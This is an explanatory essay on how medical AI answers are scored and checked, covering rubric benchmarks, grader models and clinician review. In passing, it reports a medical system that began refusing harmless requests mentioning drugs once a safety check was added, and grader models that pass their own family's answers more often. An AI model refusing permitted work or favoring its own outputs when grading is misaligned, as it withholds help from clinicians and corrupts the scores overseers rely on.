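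Every under-triaged free-text reply to the rewritten emergencies was labelled "within 24 to 48 hours". For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken. The two grader models scored only the main recommendation, not the conditions attached to it. A physician on the research team considered the sampled replies to these cases safe. AcuityBench's grader also judged the main recommendation, so some of the extra under-triage AcuityBench found in conversation may be conditional advice of this kind.

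Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because the models wrote new replies for each format. They also estimate that 60% of the free-text replies to the rewritten cases made the need for more urgent care depend on a fact the model didn't know. In real use, the patient could supply the missing fact and the model could revise its advice.

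Such advice works only if the patient follows it. The Oxford participants often didn't give the model the facts it needed, or didn't use the right suggestion when they got it. A person with ketoacidosis would have to test their ketones, recognize a high reading and go to the hospital, possibly while feeling very ill. Checking a letter answer or grading the first reply can't measure how many people would do this.

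## How should a benchmark score medical answers?

When Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested advice about ketoacidosis, their grader models marked as under-triage some replies that a physician considered safe. Whether an answer passes can therefore depend on the scoring method. No method suits every medical question, and matching a reference answer is still the best method for some.

### Questions with one checkable result

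Exact match suits medical questions with one correct answer, such as a patient's CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which measures the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. A 76-year-old woman with high blood pressure and no other risk factors gets 4 points: two for her age, one for her sex and one for her blood pressure. Any other total is wrong, however well a model explains it. The question has to name the version of the score, because European guidelines now use one without the point for sex. Facts in a patient's record, such as the date of an operation, and doses based on body weight also have one correct answer. Exact match is as easy and repeatable for these questions as it is on exams, and a model can't earn credit for a wrong answer by writing more.

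In *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reference answer is not enough for open-ended decisions. They would still use one for factual recall, recognizing what a guideline recommends, cancer staging and narrow diagnostic classification.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 people with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. At the staging step, where doctors classify how far the cancer has spread, GPT-5.1 scored 90.0 out of 100 for finding and using the right evidence but only 54.2 for the decision it reached. A grader who rewarded relevant findings and clear writing without checking the decision could easily have passed those replies.

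A benchmark should score completeness as well as accuracy, even when it tests facts in a medical record. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes a medical-record test that scores the two separately. The highest accuracy is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, but the highest completeness is 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Someone who saw only the accuracy score would think that models had almost solved the task.

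### Do exam scores predict clinical performance?

Exam scores would be useful even for open-ended care if they predicted which models give better care. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, compared models' scores on standard benchmarks with 702 results from 168 studies of clinical tasks. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Its Kendall's tau, another measure of how well two rankings agree, was 0.52. If we ignore ties, then the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task about 76% of the time, since (1 + 0.52) / 2 = 0.76.

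That is much better than a coin toss, and it supports using MedQA to screen out weak models. But GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predicted clinical performance almost as well. Its rank correlation was 0.54, and its tau implies that the model with the higher GSM8K score was also the better clinical model about 73% of the time. Much of MedQA's predictive value may therefore come from measuring general ability rather than medical knowledge.

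The comparison also favors exams, because 66% of the clinical results came from multiple-choice tests. MedQA scores predicted results on board exam questions better than results on patient cases or common patient questions. Their correlations were also weaker for communicating with patients, managing their care overall and extracting information from records. The estimates are noisy too, since each clinical task compared only 3.6 models on average and Kim and Yoon had to estimate the 42% of medical benchmark scores that nobody had published.

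The studies date from before mid-January 2025, when models still differed widely on MedQA. Score differences between the leading systems now predict almost nothing. In September 2026, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool for clinicians, announced the first perfect score on the test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Unless the company left out the faulty questions, its model also matched the answer key on questions about photographs it couldn't see.

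### The construct-validity argument

In the interview with Science News, Raji objected to medical exams on grounds of construct validity. An exam supplies the relevant facts and requires a choice, while caring for a patient also involves finding those facts, explaining the options and changing the plan when something new happens. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) adds that many medical benchmarks come from academic materials instead of clinical data, which can create an illusion of progress.

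Kim and Yoon's results partly support the argument that a test doesn't have to resemble the job if it predicts performance in it. But MedQA scores were weaker predictors of communication and overall management, which are among the skills critics say the test leaves out.

The argument also applies to newer benchmarks. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) combines four medical benchmarks, selected from 388, with its own private one into a single index. None of the five mainly tests how well a model helps patients or the public. Of the tasks whose country the researchers could identify, 94% were set in the US. A model could score higher on this index without becoming more useful to a patient in Rwanda.

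### How HealthBench adds up points

Rubrics are the main alternative to reference answers for free text. OpenAI built HealthBench, a rubric-based benchmark, with 262 doctors from 60 countries. According to TechRound, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. A grader model checks which criteria a reply meets. Each one adds up to 10 points, or subtracts points if meeting it would mislead the user.

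In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians. It has 525 cases, selected from 15,079 real conversations. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe the selection as deliberately adversarial, since some of the clinicians were trying to make the model fail. They give the scoring formula as

score for a case = (points earned − penalties) / total of the positive points

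The benchmark's score is the average over all the cases, after a deduction for long replies.

Suppose a doctor writes that a scan has found a clot in the leg of a 60-year-old man who takes ibuprofen every day for back pain. The doctor asks which anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting) to start. The reply recommends rivaroxaban, includes a question about the man's kidneys, gives the usual length of treatment and describes the signs of a clot in the lungs. It doesn't mention the ibuprofen, even though taking it with an anticoagulant could cause a serious bleed.

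| Criterion | Points | Did the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable anticoagulant | +9 | Yes |
| Advises stopping the ibuprofen | +7 | No |
| Describes signs that need emergency care | +6 | Yes |
| Asks about kidney function | +5 | Yes |
| Says how long treatment usually lasts | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends adding aspirin | −8 | No |

The reply earns 23 of the 30 positive points, or 77%. If it had also recommended aspirin, it would have scored 15/30, or 50%.

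The criterion about kidney function rewards asking for missing context. The doctor left out kidney function, which affects the choice and dose of these drugs. A correctness score would give no credit for asking about it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists recognizing the need for more context among the qualities the company wants its health tests to measure.

Models still find it hard to gather and clarify information. *InclusionMed* sorted the criteria in HealthBench Professional into eight types, including that one, and compared the ten models that ranked highest on its index. That type had the lowest median pass rate, at 66.1%, and was the weakest for seven of the ten models.

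Good criteria don't help if the model never receives the whole conversation. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up, such as requesting a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that the standard testing software passed on only the last message. When they passed on everything, their own company's system scored 66.0% instead of 61.0%, with no change to the system itself. Nearly all of the gain came from those 115 cases, where scores rose by about 23 points on average.

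### What the scores show

At launch, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 without the clinical tools scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and doctors' replies scored 43.7.

Models have improved since then. In the November 2026 results from *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 on planning and carrying out treatment, 67.7 on assessment and diagnosis, and 61.4 on research and teaching. It ranked first or second of the ten models on every type of task. All ten scored higher on communicating with patients (median 69.1) than on clinical decisions (median 55.5), so a high overall score can partly reflect good communication.

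The original HealthBench no longer separates models well. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran it on eight models, from leading ones to small, cheap ones, and dropped it because their scores were so close together, with a standard deviation of 4 points or less.

Doctors scored only 43.7 on criteria that doctors wrote. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, produced a similar result. Physicians wrote replies to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians scored them. The replies met 34% of the criteria on average. Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on the full benchmark, though a stricter grader scored them.

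One explanation is that the models' replies are better. OpenAI had a panel of physicians compare its models' replies with those other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher, so the models' lead doesn't depend entirely on rubrics. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and physicians may favor long, well-organized replies, as the judges in Rwanda seemed to.

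The other explanation is that a rubric rewards completeness, while doctors write what they think the reader needs. A doctor may see no reason to tell a colleague how long treatment for a clot lasts. Both are probably partly true, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributes.

### One case, four verdicts

The case of the man with the clot also shows how much the verdict can depend on the scoring method. Suppose the reference answer is apixaban, another suitable anticoagulant, and that on a panel of ten doctors, six choose apixaban, three rivaroxaban and one heparin injections. Under the credit rule from script concordance tests, rivaroxaban earns 3/6, or 0.5. Suppose also that doctors using a severity scale like NOHARM's agree that leaving out the ibuprofen warning could cause severe harm.

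The table compares the long reply with two shorter ones. The second reply recommends apixaban and stopping the ibuprofen, and the third is only the word "apixaban".

| Method | Long reply, no ibuprofen warning | Short reply with the warning | "Apixaban" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the drug | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |
| Panel votes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rubric | 77% | 53% | 30% |
| Severe error | Yes | No | Yes |

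Only the short reply with the warning avoids a severe error, and scoring by severity is the only method that ranks it above all the others. Exact match and panel votes can't distinguish it from the one-word reply because both depend only on which drug the reply names. The rubric gives points for the warning, but the long reply, which leaves it out, earns enough points for other useful details to make up for it.

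Giving the warning more weight wouldn't be enough. Even if it were worth the full 10 points, the long reply would still score higher, with 23/33 (70%) against 19/33 (58%) for the short one. That order is partly justified, because the long reply contains more good advice. But a doctor who followed it and forgot about the ibuprofen could cause a fatal bleed.

### A reference in smaller pieces

The objection that a rubric is only a reference answer split into parts is partly right. Zhou and colleagues warn that a benchmark that breaks its reference answer into steps can replace answer matching with step matching. A response that reaches a good decision by another route then loses points for leaving out steps it didn't need.

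The wording of the criteria determines how much of the old problem returns. If the first criterion in the invented rubric were "recommends apixaban" instead of "recommends a suitable anticoagulant", the long reply would fall from 77% to 47%, below the short one, because one doctor preferred one of two good drugs. Rubric writers for PhysAssistBench, another medical benchmark, are told to check the reasoning where a conclusion is debatable, which would avoid this.

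Rubrics improve on a single reference answer. They can accept alternatives, penalize harmful additions, reward asking a question and show developers which criteria a model fails. They can also penalize excessive caution, which a test that counted only harmful advice would miss. Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system a check for dangerous combinations of drugs and patients. When they applied it to every type of task, the system began refusing harmless requests that happened to mention a drug, and its score on a 50-case sample fell by 13.8 points.

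But rubrics reflect their writers' opinions. Doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed, even when they had the criteria. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that three or more physicians reviewed each of the benchmark's examples. That should remove some individual quirks, but not opinions that most of the reviewers share.

Rubrics also tend to reward longer replies, as counting omissions does. HealthBench Professional deducts points for long replies, which reduces this advantage but gives developers a new incentive to tune length to the scoring. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters per reply. A length that scores well on the benchmark may be too long for a doctor to read between patients.

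The most serious weakness is that averages hide rare, dangerous replies. Suppose each case has 30 positive points and one reply in 20 contains advice that carries the full 10-point penalty. The cost to the overall score is

0.05 × 10/30 ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points

A model could recover those points by being slightly more complete everywhere else. For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were 1.1 points apart at launch.

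Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in cancer care. Models' average scores for following safety rules ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100. Yet at the staging step, the median model broke at least one rule in 87.7% of cases. Both can be true because each case had four or five safety rules on average, and a reply that breaks one of five still scores 80%. Breaking a rule wouldn't always injure the patient, but a hospital would want to see both numbers.

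### Designs that fix particular faults

Several newer benchmarks change the scoring to deal with one or more of these weaknesses.

The simplest change is to store more than one reference answer, as MORQA does for medical questions. One answer is not enough in cancer treatment, where experts often disagree. Zhou and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which 12 expert boards each reviewed the same 50 simulated cases. On average, their recommendations matched the central consensus 62% of the time, and less often where the evidence was weak. A benchmark that stored only the consensus would give these boards an average score of 62%. Extra reference answers would help only if someone had thought of the alternatives in advance.

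Zhang and colleagues instead wrote criteria for individual patients. They divided care into six stages, from the first tests to follow-up, and identified 941 points at which a doctor had to make a decision. At each point, models were given only the records available by then. The researchers filled in reusable templates with each patient's details, which produced 17,688 criteria, or about 19 per decision. They also recorded whether a model made a wrong decision or left one out.

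This detail revealed faults that an overall score would hide. Scores for decision quality ranged from 56.8 to 94.7 in diagnosis but from 8.9 to 56.0 in staging. Wrong decisions were the main problem in staging, while omissions were more common in the first tests and in follow-up. When the researchers' prompts listed the points to cover, models made better decisions but followed safety rules less well and added more claims that the record didn't support. Testing only one style of prompt would not have shown this trade-off.

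Zheng and colleagues were concerned about replies that collect scattered points but cover too little to be useful. In ClinConsensus, a reply therefore earns nothing unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria, which is roughly the average for the physicians' replies. If a reply meets *s* criteria and *s* is at least 10,

credit = (*s* − 9) / 21

The median physician's reply met only nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' replies would receive no credit. Zheng and colleagues say the threshold is not a safety standard.

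The formula also has a side effect. The following table compares two models that each answer two cases.

| Criteria met in the two cases | Average share met | Average credit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 0 and 20 | 33% | 26% |

The second model gives one fairly complete reply and one useless reply, yet scores about five times as high as the consistent model. A threshold meant to discourage incomplete answers can therefore give an unreliable model the higher score. The criteria also all count equally, so omitting a safety warning lowers the score no more than omitting a courtesy. Zheng and colleagues leave weighting the criteria and penalizing unsafe advice to future work.

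If a benchmark marks each quality separately, nobody has to decide how much one is worth compared with another. CQA-Eval has raters judge correctness, relevance and the disclosure of risks separately. The long reply about the clot would do well on the first two and badly on the third. A reader could see that problem from the separate marks, but not from a score of 77%.

Zhou and colleagues go further and propose a safety gate. Clinicians would give a reply 0 to 2 points in each of six areas, including use of evidence, comparison of options and attention to the patient's preferences. But the total would count only if the reply contained no unsafe recommendation or invented evidence. If the clinicians considered the missing ibuprofen warning unsafe, the long reply would fail no matter how many points it earned. This is closer to how a hospital would treat such advice.

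The rubric is preliminary, and Zhou and colleagues don't report a trial of it. A pass-fail gate would also make disagreements between raters matter more. If two clinicians disagreed about whether an omission was unsafe, one would pass the reply and the other would fail it. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least two trained raters for each case, with a way to settle disagreements.

### Scoring the steps and their cost

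Some models now order tests, read the results and decide what to do next. A benchmark that scores only the final diagnosis does not assess what the model did to the patient before reaching it.

*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, July 2026) proposes scoring the model's whole process. The score would reflect whether each action was sensible at that point and whether the model avoided unsafe steps and unnecessary tests, referrals and costs. In the paper's example, a patient arrives at an emergency department with abdominal pain. A model that finds the cause after a few well-chosen tests has done better than one that reaches the same diagnosis through a long series of scans, but a correctness score would rate them equally.

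Scoring cost as well would penalize responses that recommend many tests of uncertain value, which NOHARM barely penalizes. Cost couldn't be the only score, though, because doing nothing costs the least and would score best.

To address the problem of step matching, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose that benchmarks define an acceptable range of practice instead of one correct path. Expert panels would have to agree on the range for every case and keep it up to date, and the article doesn't test whether they could.

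PhysicianBench already scores some of this process. In each of its 100 cases, a model works in a simulated electronic health record, where it looks up information, places orders and writes notes. The cases have 670 checkpoints in total, and a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in that case. The best of the ten models in the *InclusionMed* analysis, Claude Fable 5.1, passed about 91% of the checkpoints but only 62% of the cases.

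The lower figure is closer to what a doctor needs to know before letting the model finish a task unsupervised. But an incomplete note and a dangerous order count equally as failures, so the figure should be reported with a measure of severity.

### General models against medical tools

The choice of scoring may also help explain a dispute about which systems doctors should use. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, a 2026 paper in Nature Medicine found that general models, including Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better than medical tools such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert. But on NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found that several systems that search medical references did better than general-purpose models.

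OpenEvidence objected that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because general models had already seen common test questions. That concern is fair for public exams, but it applies equally to the company's own perfect score on MedQA. Prior exposure is less likely to explain any lead on the 100 real clinical queries that the researchers assembled for the study.

Those queries have a different weakness, which is poor agreement between raters. *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation* reports 1,800 annotations by clinicians, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.10 to 0.20 for individual scores. The averages can still be informative, because random differences between raters largely cancel out over many ratings. But a preference that most of the raters shared, such as one for longer replies, would still bias the averages.

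The study also excluded refusals, while NOHARM scores a reply that recommends nothing as leaving out every action the patient needed. Excluding refusals helps the systems that refuse most often. If those were the medical tools, the study would have understated the general models' lead, so the different handling of refusals could not explain why the two comparisons disagree.

A more promising explanation is that the two comparisons reward different things. One of the three parts of the Nature Medicine study was HealthBench, which gives points for completeness and communication. NOHARM gives most of its weight to errors that could cause severe harm. In the invented case, the long reply scores better on the rubric, but the short one scores better when errors are weighted by severity. If general models tend to write replies like the long one and medical tools tend to write replies like the short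 one, the two benchmarks would rank them in opposite orders without either being wrong.

galsapir (2026), in *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?*, makes a related criticism of the real-query test, arguing that it measures something much narrower than how good the systems are for medicine.

However, the comparisons also used different cases and different sets of systems, either of which could explain the result. In PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, Medscape, a medical publisher, advertises strong results for its own tool on both NOHARM and HealthBench Professional. If that is right, a system doesn't have to give up one kind of score to get the other.

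Researchers could settle the question by collecting one set of replies from both kinds of system and scoring it twice, once with HealthBench's points and once with NOHARM's severity ratings. If the order reversed, the scoring method would explain the difference between the studies. If the same systems led both times, the difference would have to come from the cases or systems each study chose.

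## When does a person still need to check the answers?

People check medical answers for two purposes. They mark test answers to measure how good a model is, and mistakes in marking distort the score. They also review answers in a clinic before a patient acts on them, where a mistake can injure someone.

Grader models now do most of the marking, partly because they are fast. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of grader models in healthcare, describes one that judged a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for physicians.

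### How closely grader models match doctors

Researchers can test a grader on the HealthBench cases that doctors marked. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, as a grader. The researchers scored the model against each doctor's marks, and each doctor against the other doctors who had marked the same case. Their measure, macro F1, averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by marking nearly everything "met".

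Gemma scored 0.698 and the doctors scored 0.672, neither of which is high. Someone who marked at random but passed the same share of criteria as the doctors (77%) would score about 0.50.

The check covered only HealthBench's 34 general criteria, which apply to many conversations. Most of the benchmark's criteria apply to only one conversation, and on those Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1, the grader OpenAI uses. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two graders mark the same replies from one model, Gemma gave them 59.9 and a Qwen model 69.3. OpenAI had reported 53.0 for that model, using GPT-4.1 and its own set of replies. Subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for Gemma's leniency, because Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the general criteria, so scores are comparable only when the same grader produced them.

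The most encouraging result comes from real patients' use of an assistant that answers questions about surgery at the Mayo Clinic. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,285 interactions that 112 patients had with it between March and August 2026. Two physicians independently classified each interaction and settled their disagreements. A grader model then classified the same interactions.

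| Physicians' verdict | Interactions | Grader agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer to a question within the assistant's scope | 884 | 94.1% |
| Faulty answer to a question within its scope | 324 | 90.7% |
| Rightly declined or redirected a question outside its scope | 44 | 95.5% |
| Answered a question it should have declined | 33 | 84.9% |
| All | 1,285 | 93.1% |

Kappa was 0.852. The grader did worst on the last type of interaction, which the researchers call false positives, but 33 cases are too few to be sure this weakness is real.

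The grader flagged 372 of the assistant's replies, including 322 of the 357 that the physicians judged faulty in one way or the other. A doctor who read only the flagged replies would read 29% of the total and see 90% of the faulty ones. The doctor would miss the other 35 faulty replies, which make up about one in 26 of the 913 that the grader passed.

The Mayo grader had written definitions, worked examples and approved clinical guidance to consult. Graders do worse when asked for a general impression. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from questions that doctors had answered in online medical communities. On this benchmark, a grader's overall scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.54 when the grader checked separate criteria. The overall scores were too generous, partly because the grader favored long replies and overlooked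 safety hazards.

That comparison used 50 cases and two physicians. With so few cases, the size of the advantage is uncertain. The 95% intervals are about 0 to 0.50 for the lower correlation and about 0.31 to 0.71 for the higher one. The physicians also seem to have marked with the same criteria, which would favor the grader that used them. Even with the criteria, that grader agreed with the physicians less (a macro F1 of 0.76) than they agreed with each other (0.89).

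### Faults that an average hides

A grader can match doctors on average and still favor particular models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine grader models mark five models' answers to 3,800 questions. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority view. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 against the majority view of the other nine.

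Five of the graders had also written some of the answers. Four of them passed their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than graders from other model families passed those same answers. By the physicians' marks, the two models with the best answers were only 9.4 points apart, so a bias of that size could reverse their order. One possible cause is that a model which has learned a false fact will state it when answering and accept it when marking.

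Combining graders hardly helped. The best group of five had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

The graders also rarely declined to mark an answer. Seven of the nine declined no more than about half a percent of answers overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never declined in 19,000 answers. The typical physician declined to mark 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. A laboratory that relies on its grader to flag answers for a person to check may therefore receive no flags.

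Graders also have trouble judging omissions and harm. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five older open models marked 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models averaged 98% accuracy on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but 68% on whether it left something out and 70% on how much harm it could do. Most of the severe errors on NOHARM were omissions, so graders of this kind would be least reliable at spotting the most common type of severe error.

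Doctors also have trouble agreeing on safety. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked which of two replies was safer, the grader's agreement with clinicians (kappa) was 0.311, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.306. On the other four qualities, the grader's agreement with clinicians was between 0.57 and 0.61.

### Why agreement does not show who is right

Several of these studies treat agreement between doctors as the standard a grader should reach. A grader that reaches it can stand in for one more doctor on the panel, but the panel itself may be wrong.

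Suppose two doctors each give the right mark with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

On HealthBench, doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases. The formula gives that figure whether each doctor is right 87% of the time or 13% of the time. The agreement rate alone can't rule out the 13% figure, so we reject it based on what we already know about doctors.

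Shared mistakes are more likely. If the doctors and the grader all rely on a guideline that was withdrawn last year, they will agree with each other but wrongly accept every reply that follows it.

Two raters can also have the same agreement rate but make very different mistakes. A doctor who disagrees with colleagues about whether a reply is too blunt does less harm than a grader that passes a reply recommending a tenfold overdose.

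In the Mayo Clinic study, the grader rejected 50 replies that the physicians had accepted. In three cases, the reason it gave was that an important warning or precaution was missing. The study counts these as the grader's errors because it used the physicians' verdicts as the reference. But some of the warnings may have been needed, so matching a reference verdict can mislead in the same way as matching a reference answer.

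Planting known errors gives better evidence of a grader's accuracy. In the study of 1,080 answers, the researchers also wrote 35 plausible replies that contradicted medical consensus. The five graders caught nearly all of them, and the one failure involved a subtle false statement about how a rare tick-borne disease spreads. The test is easy to repeat for omissions by deleting a necessary warning from a good reply and checking whether the grader flags its absence.

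A grader can therefore do most of the marking if it has explicit criteria and comes from a different model family than the models it marks. Doctors still need to write or approve the criteria and read a sample of the marks, including some for replies that the grader passed. At the Mayo Clinic, a doctor who read 100 random passes would have expected to find about four faulty ones, all of which would have been missed by checking only the rejected replies.

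### Doctors working with a model

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors review a model's answers well in a clinic, though the task seems simpler there because they know the patient and can correct the model.

The team behind NOHARM ran a randomized study with 101 US attending physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions:

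- conventional resources, such as internet searches and medical references, without AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource, including AI

Wu and colleagues used the benchmark's rubrics and grader to score the resulting 606 plans, 202 for each condition. Plans from both conditions that allowed AI scored higher than plans written with conventional resources. The gap was wider between physicians who actually used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomized, and keener or more careful doctors may have been more likely to use it.

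The assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the 222 cases where a physician messaged the assistant at least once, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and physicians who sent more didn't score higher. The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often gave appropriate advice that the physician then left out.

Physicians also recommended useful actions that the assistant had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, including any bad ones, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the assistant's alone. In practice, the physicians tended to discard the assistant's contributions.

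Physicians may have had good reason to drop some of the advice. NOHARM also penalizes tests of uncertain value only lightly, which helps the score of a long combined list. And the physicians were writing their own plans with help, not reviewing a finished answer. Physicians who review a finished answer might be less likely to delete things and more likely to overlook mistakes.

An earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It randomly gave 50 physicians access to a language model or only to conventional resources. Access to the model made no significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

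Critics of mandatory review can cite these results. If a model alone outscores a doctor who uses it, requiring a doctor to make the final decision could make the average answer worse. But in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial, students who used a model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone. A higher average also doesn't show that the unreviewed model makes fewer of the rare fatal errors that review is mainly meant to catch.

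### Mistakes that reviewers accept

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

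| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The product was simulated, and users might soon stop trusting a real one that was wrong 30% of the time. A more accurate product could be more dangerous in one respect, because reviewers who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them.

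Language models have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in which some physicians saw wrong recommendations from a model. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) says that this lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. Accuracy fell even though the physicians had trained in the use of AI and were free to ignore the model.

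*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that adding an explanation to an AI's answer doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to verify. A link to the blood test behind a recommendation should therefore be more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of reasoning.

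Many clinics already ask doctors to review replies that language models draft to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit the ones they used, and didn't consistently save time.

Frequent editing doesn't prove that review works, because a doctor could rewrite the greeting, shorten two paragraphs and still leave a wrong dose in the third. The studies commonly measured the length of messages and how much of the text clinicians changed, but we can't tell from either how many errors remained. The best estimates of what reviewers miss therefore still come from experiments on diagnosis, where the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

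Omissions are probably harder to catch than wrong statements. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 201 drafted replies to real primary care messages. Among replies to messages that weren't purely clerical, 37% fell short on gathering information. To correct such a draft, a doctor has to think of the missing question. Wu and colleagues likewise point out that incomplete advice looks just like complete advice to someone who trusts it.

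### Reviewing everything or only some answers

Reviewing fewer answers saves a clinic time but lets more harmful answers through. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 answers, 30 of them harmful, and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful answers they read. If software flags 200 answers that include 24 of the harmful ones, reviewers who read only those 200 would catch about 17 harmful answers, compared with 21 if they read all 1,000.

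| | Review all 1,000 | Review the flagged 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers among those reviewed | 30 | 24 |
| Harmful answers caught | 21 | 16.8 |
| Harmful answers that reach patients | 9 | 13.2 |
| Answers read for each one caught | 48 | 12 |

Reviewing only the flagged answers takes a fifth as much work as reviewing every answer and catches four fifths as many harmful ones. At two minutes an answer, the clinic spends about 24 minutes for each harmful answer it catches, compared with 95 minutes when it reviews everything.

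The remaining 800 answers contain 6 harmful ones. Reading all 800 would take nearly 27 hours and catch about 4 of the 6. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm those errors would cause. Most people would spend that time to prevent 4 deaths, but not to prevent 4 unnecessary trips to a pharmacy.

The catch rate may also change with the workload. If reviewers with a fifth as much to read caught 87.5% of the harmful answers instead of 70%, they would catch 21 of the 24, the same number as if they had read everything and caught 70%.

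The table assumes that reviewers never make a good answer worse. Suppose instead that they turn 1% of the good answers they read into harmful ones, for example by deleting a warning that seemed unnecessary. Reviewing everything then creates 9.7 new harmful answers from the 970 good ones, and a total of 18.7 harmful answers reach patients. Reviewing only the flagged 200 creates 1.8, and a total of 15 reach patients. Under this assumption, full review is both more dangerous and more expensive than reviewing only the flagged answers.

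The two policies do equally well when reviewers spoil about 0.5% of good answers, or one in 190. If reviewers spoil more than 2.2%, reviewing everything does more harm than reviewing nothing. Physicians in the randomized study often dropped good advice, so a clinic shouldn't assume that its own reviewers never spoil a good answer.

### How to choose the answers

The example depends on a flag that finds 24 of 30 harmful answers. The simplest flags are rules about content, such as sending every answer that mentions a blood thinner, pregnancy or chest pain to a doctor. These rules are easy to understand, but they catch only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

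A second approach is for the system to answer only when it seems confident and pass other questions to a person. Researchers describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, recommend plotting one against the other, so that a hospital can see how many questions its doctors must answer to reach a given error rate.

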